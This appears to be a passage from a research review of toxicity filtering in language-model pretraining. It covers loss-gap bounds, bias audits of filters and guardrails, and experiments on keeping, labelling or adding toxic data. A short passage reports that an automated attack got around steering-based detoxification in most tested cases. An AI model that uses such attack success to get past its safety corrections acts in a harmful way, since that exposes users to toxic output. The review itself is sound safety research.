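The filter lowers a text's probability only once, but the loss averages that penalty over all the text's tokens. With $e = 10^{-8}$ and $n = 100$, the filter can add at most 18.4 / 100, or about 0.18, to the loss.

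A filter with this setting could reject texts about women whenever possible and accept everything else. If half of what the model writes is about women, only about one in 100 million of the texts that pass the filter would be. Yet the loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by only 0.18, about as much as DeepMind's strictest training filter added on the cleanest documents. The test is more sensitive on short texts, since the loss on a 20-token tweet can rise by up to 0.92.

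The paper's pseudocode for this filter appears to reverse the acceptance rule. It defines the score as the probability that a text is toxic, but always accepts texts that score at or above the threshold, which would let the toxic ones through. The paper gives the correct rule for the test-time filter the team actually used, which accepts texts below the threshold. The bound holds either way, because the proof uses only the minimum acceptance rate and the fact that $Z$ cannot exceed 1.

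DeepMind calculated that a test-time filter returning the best of four texts would produce loss gaps of at most 0.09 to 0.13 across the gender and ethnic groups. These figures can't show that the filter is fair, even though they look harmless and similar for every group.

A training-set filter deletes documents outright, so it has no minimum acceptance rate and the bound does not strictly apply. Welbl and colleagues argue that the problem still carries over. If a model reproduced its corpus perfectly, filtering its output and training a second model on the result would amount to filtering the corpus. If the second model also reproduced its training data perfectly, it would inherit both the small loss gap and the bias. They conclude that a large gap can be evidence of bias, but that a small gap is not evidence that bias is absent. The gaps for female actors, Hispanic-Americans and AAE therefore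 remain evidence of harm, and may understate it.

### Newer corpora and filters

Later studies have tested many more filters on newer web text. They examine which texts the filters would remove but do not train models on the remainder, so they provide evidence about the probable cause of DeepMind's loss gaps without measuring the gaps themselves.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl pages from August 2024. They looked for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped those people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonized countries and for related minorities in the West, such as African-Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

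| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
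| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Both word lists removed text about women more often than text about men of the same origin. C4's makers used the Shutterstock list, which consists largely of sexual vocabulary, so DeepMind's corpus had this bias before Perspective scored any documents. Some of these removals were probably intended, because the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The two similarity filters, which select for quality, removed text about men more often and left in most of the toxic sentences.

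In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, Perspective removed about 0.1% of mentions in every group. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's finding, because they removed single sentences that scored at least 0.8, while DeepMind removed whole documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. A classifier that is nearly neutral at one threshold can be biased at another. Their method covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it misses phrases such as "a Mexican woman".

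The evidence on dialect agrees with DeepMind's but is less certain than it looks. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language (which DeepMind calls AAE). By their count, the C4 word list reduced the number of AAE documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%.

They then ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality on RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, and 13 gave AAE documents lower average scores than documents in White Mainstream English. Average scores don't show how many documents each filter would delete.

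A bigger weakness is how Deas and colleagues identified AAE. They used the same dialect classifier as DeepMind and selected documents that it gave a probability of at least 0.8. When three native speakers checked documents from C4, they found features of AAE in only 31% of those with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some of the "AAE" that the filters marked down was junk that a quality filter should remove. DeepMind's use of the classifier is safer because DeepMind applied it to tweets, the kind of text it was fitted on.

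The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), also covers guardrails, which are models that screen what users write and what a chatbot answers. It tested four training-data filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, and the other two guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often. The HateBase list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%) because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

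The researchers calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't apply to web text in general. This can distort comparisons between groups, especially for those four filters. If the other three filters rarely flag sentences about transgender people, the Shutterstock list will account for a larger share of the flagged ones even if it flags both groups' sentences at the same rate. The researchers didn't use the guardrails to select sentences, so the guardrail results are somewhat stronger evidence.

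Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. Their most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information or expressed a political view.

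These figures are not error rates for the filters, because Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and those are likely to include an unusual number of mistaken flags. The two students agreed on 85% of sentences, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.46. They were also deciding whether text should stay in a corpus, not whether it was toxic, and a person can reasonably want to keep a toxic sentence.

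## Deciding whether to remove toxic text before training

Welbl and colleagues also noticed in passing that strict filtering made the model worse at recognizing toxicity. PPLM's toxicity classifier, which relies on the model's internal representations, had an F1 score of 0.78 on the standard model and 0.73 on the strictly filtered one, train-filter@0.05. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are toxic and the share of toxic texts that are flagged.) The researchers thought the drop might weaken self-debiasing, which uses a model's own toxicity predictions to steer what it writes.

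One small drop in one classifier proves little, but it complicates the developer's choice, because the text that teaches a model to write insults also teaches it to recognize them. The main options are:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Delete documents strictly | Cuts toxicity in the model itself | Harms general quality, coverage of marginalized groups and recognition of toxicity |
| Delete only the highest scorers | Loses less harmless text | Cuts toxicity less |
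| Label toxic text and keep it | The model still learns what toxicity looks like | Mistaken labels still do harm |
| Keep toxic text and correct the model after training | Developers can fix mistakes without starting again | Attackers can get around the correction |
| Filter outputs | Easy to change, and the best single method in DeepMind's automatic tests | Uses more computation, and anyone running their own copy can switch it off |

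### How strict a filter to use

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested the first two options with far more models than DeepMind did in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and of the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, academic papers and other sources. For the toxicity experiments, they deleted documents whose Perspective scores were above a threshold, and they tried five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned the models on toxicity detection and question answering and tested them on those tasks.

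The table gives their results for C4, as average changes from the model trained on all the data.

| Documents deleted | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
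| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by about a third and toxicity detection by less than 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 nearly tripled the loss in detection. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples of hate speech. The score on its fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A model trained on strictly filtered text can apparently still learn to spot ordinary toxicity but struggles more with hard cases.

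These results favour deleting only documents with high toxicity scores, but a developer can't judge how strict a filter is from its threshold alone. The 0.5 threshold removed 24% of Longpre and colleagues' data, whereas only 0.6% of documents in DeepMind's copy of C4 scored that high. The difference is probably partly because Longpre and colleagues' version of C4 still contained the pages with obscenities and slurs.

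They suggest that question answering may have suffered simply because the models had less data, but their own results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. A separate quality filter, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books, deleted 54% of C4 and still improved question answering performance by 0.7%, so what a filter deletes seems to matter more than how much it deletes. In the Pile, books were more profane and sexually explicit than average but also scored higher for quality, so a toxicity filter removes some good prose. That fits the poor results of DeepMind's strictly filtered model on LAMBADA, which uses passages from novels.

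Longpre and colleagues advise developers to protect a model's ability to recognize toxicity when pretraining it and to curb its toxic output afterwards. They did not repeat their training runs or measure how well the models handled text by or about marginalized groups.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxic training text can make a model less toxic. They trained 1-billion-parameter models of the open Olmo design on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points while keeping the amount of C4 constant, so the toxic text never replaced clean text. They trained two models on each mixture.

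Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity then disturbs them too. The researchers define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

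$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny transformer with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of them.

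For the real models, the researchers tested how well a simple classifier could detect toxicity from each attention head, one of the many small units that pass information between tokens. With 25% 4chan data, average accuracy rose by about 0.9 percentage points, and more heads reached high accuracy. This supports the idea that toxicity had become easier to separate, but they measured entanglement directly only in the tiny transformer.

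They then tried to detoxify the models. Their main method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. They also tried prompting for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

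| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
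| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic when both received the same treatment. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

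However, the same steering strength raises the loss more in the 4chan model, so it is fairer to compare results at a similar loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model then loses its advantage, scoring 14.3 with medium steering at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scores 13.3 with strong steering at 2.88. The strongly steered clean model also beats the weakly steered 4chan model on this benchmark, though at a higher loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model keeps a large advantage, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8 at nearly equal loss. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of benchmark, because the researchers had also used ToxiGen texts to find which heads detect toxicity.

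The DPO result supports their argument most strongly, because DPO made the 4chan model much less toxic on both benchmarks at almost the same loss as the clean model. Supervised fine-tuning made little difference to either.

Li and colleagues overstate their results when they call them a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. They scored all the outputs with Perspective, whose false alarms become a serious problem once a model produces little toxic text. No people rated the text, and the models were small. The "clean" corpus was C4, the same data DeepMind had used to train its standard model. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers add abusive forum posts to ordinary web text, but not whether deleting 15% or 78% of C4 makes a model harder to correct.

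They also did not measure coverage, and one of their side results is concerning. They used a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments to find each model's toxicity direction, then listed the 50 tokens closest to it. The 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's includes "Gay". Steering a model away from such a direction might also steer it away from harmless text about those groups.

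### Labelling toxic text and keeping it

A developer can also label toxic text in the training data. Li and colleagues tested two such methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues, which add a toxicity score or a short description to each training text. The user begins each prompt with the label for non-toxic text. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell to 22.0 and 19.0, but on RealToxicityPrompts it was 28.3 and 30.1, hardly better than the untreated clean model's 31.2.

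Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, kept toxic sentences in the training text but did not reward the model for predicting them. The model still has to predict the harmless text that follows, such as a calm reply to an insult, which encourages it to represent the insult accurately. In the simpler version, toxic tokens add nothing to the loss, while the harsher version adds a penalty of $-\ln(1-p)$, which grows with the probability $p$ that the model gives to the toxic token.

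The researchers applied this to the last 4 billion tokens of training for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Both versions recognized toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and their toxic output did not increase as that model's did. Training on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, which suggests that a model needs training on toxic text to recognize it.

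This approach still depends on a classifier. Wang and colleagues found the harsher version more sensitive to false positives than the simpler one, since it teaches the model not to write flagged text even when that text is harmless. Even in the simpler version, if the classifier wrongly flags a sentence in African-American English, the model reads the sentence without learning to write one like it. Compared with deleting the sentence, this should help preserve the model's understanding of the dialect more than its ability to write it.

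### Correcting the model later

*Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's December 2021 report on its large language model Gopher, argues for dealing with many harms after pretraining. Welbl and several of his co-authors contributed to the report, which cites the expense of retraining large models and the greater speed of correcting a later stage. The right behaviour also depends on the application, since a chatbot should avoid toxic language but a translator may need to preserve it. One model may also have to both write answers and judge them, and only judging requires it to model toxic text well.

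The Gopher team acknowledged that whether later correction works is an empirical question. If it doesn't work, the mistake remains until the next model is trained. Wang and colleagues object that attackers have repeatedly got around such corrections, and that the danger is greatest when anyone can download and modify the model.

Li and colleagues' own results illustrate the problem. When they tested their strongly steered models with an automated attack using 200 harmful requests, it succeeded on 46% of requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. Both rates are high, and the difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

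Filtering outputs has the same weakness when users run the model themselves. A company that runs its model on its own servers can enforce the filter and replace a biased classifier as soon as it has a better one. Until then, the output filter blocks harmless text about the same groups whose mentions a training filter would have deleted.

### Where deletion works better

The best argument for deletion is that users cannot easily get a model to produce what it never learned. Recent evidence comes from attempts to remove narrow fields of knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, a safe stand-in for subjects such as biological weapons. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens, either by excluding those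 tokens from the loss or by also replacing them with a placeholder.

Hiding the tokens was much more effective than filtering documents. It left the largest model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Scores in biology fell slightly with token filtering, and scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

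The effect of hiding medical tokens was also hard to reverse. An attacker retraining the largest model on medical text needed 13 times as many tokens as when the researchers had instead used a leading method to remove knowledge from a finished model.

These models still learned to refuse medical questions after filtering. After the same refusal training, the model with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Document filtering worked badly here because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

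Rathi and Radford explain why this need not contradict the findings on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic language consists largely of words that the model has also seen in harmless contexts, so the model has to identify how someone is using them. The researchers' filtered models struggled with a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease.

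The drawbacks of filtering also depend on what is removed. A developer may want to remove everything about making a weapon from the training data, but a model trained without any insults will be a poor moderator. An overly broad toxicity filter also removes text by and about particular groups of people, whereas an overly broad medical filter removes some biology. Token-level filtering could reduce that harm by removing an insult and keeping the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford did not test it on toxicity, and a classifier biased against a dialect would still delete phrases written in it.

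Welbl and colleagues wrote that the trade-off between detoxifying a model and serving marginalized groups well is "not necessarily unavoidable", particularly if future classifiers are less biased. This is plausible for coverage, since a filter that made fewer mistakes about dialect and identity terms would delete less harmless text. But even a perfect filter would remove the examples from which a model learns to recognize toxicity, so the developer would have to supply them later.

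### What developers disclose

Developers rarely explain which option they chose. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harmful-content filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. They list only four model families whose developers used a toxicity classifier: Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning. Descriptions have also become vaguer. In its Gemma report, Google mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without saying which ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that interest has moved from filtering training data to measures taken after training. They report that Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text but did not remove it, and used the information later.

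A company may filter its training data without saying so. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. Outsiders often cannot check this. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, reports that "next to nothing" is known about the data behind Claude.

Two reports that do give reasons cite the 2021 study. In one, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the Falcon team filtered adult content by web address alone, using a list of 4.6 million banned domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. They wanted to avoid over-filtering minority content, a problem Welbl and colleagues had found with classifiers, and losing legal and medical pages, a problem with word lists.

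Meta did no additional filtering of the datasets for Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) gives three reasons: the model would be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, filtering might accidentally erase some demographic groups, and safety training would need fewer examples. The earlier findings on recognition and coverage support the first two. For the third, the paper cites Welbl and colleagues, among others, but their study included no safety training. Meta says it also observed this effect but gives no figures.

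Meta's team estimated that about 0.2% of Llama 2's training documents were likely to be toxic. They scored each line and averaged the results, which can hide a few abusive lines in a long document. They acknowledged that Llama 2 did not beat other models on toxicity, possibly because they had not filtered the data aggressively. They warned developers not to deploy the base model without further safety measures.
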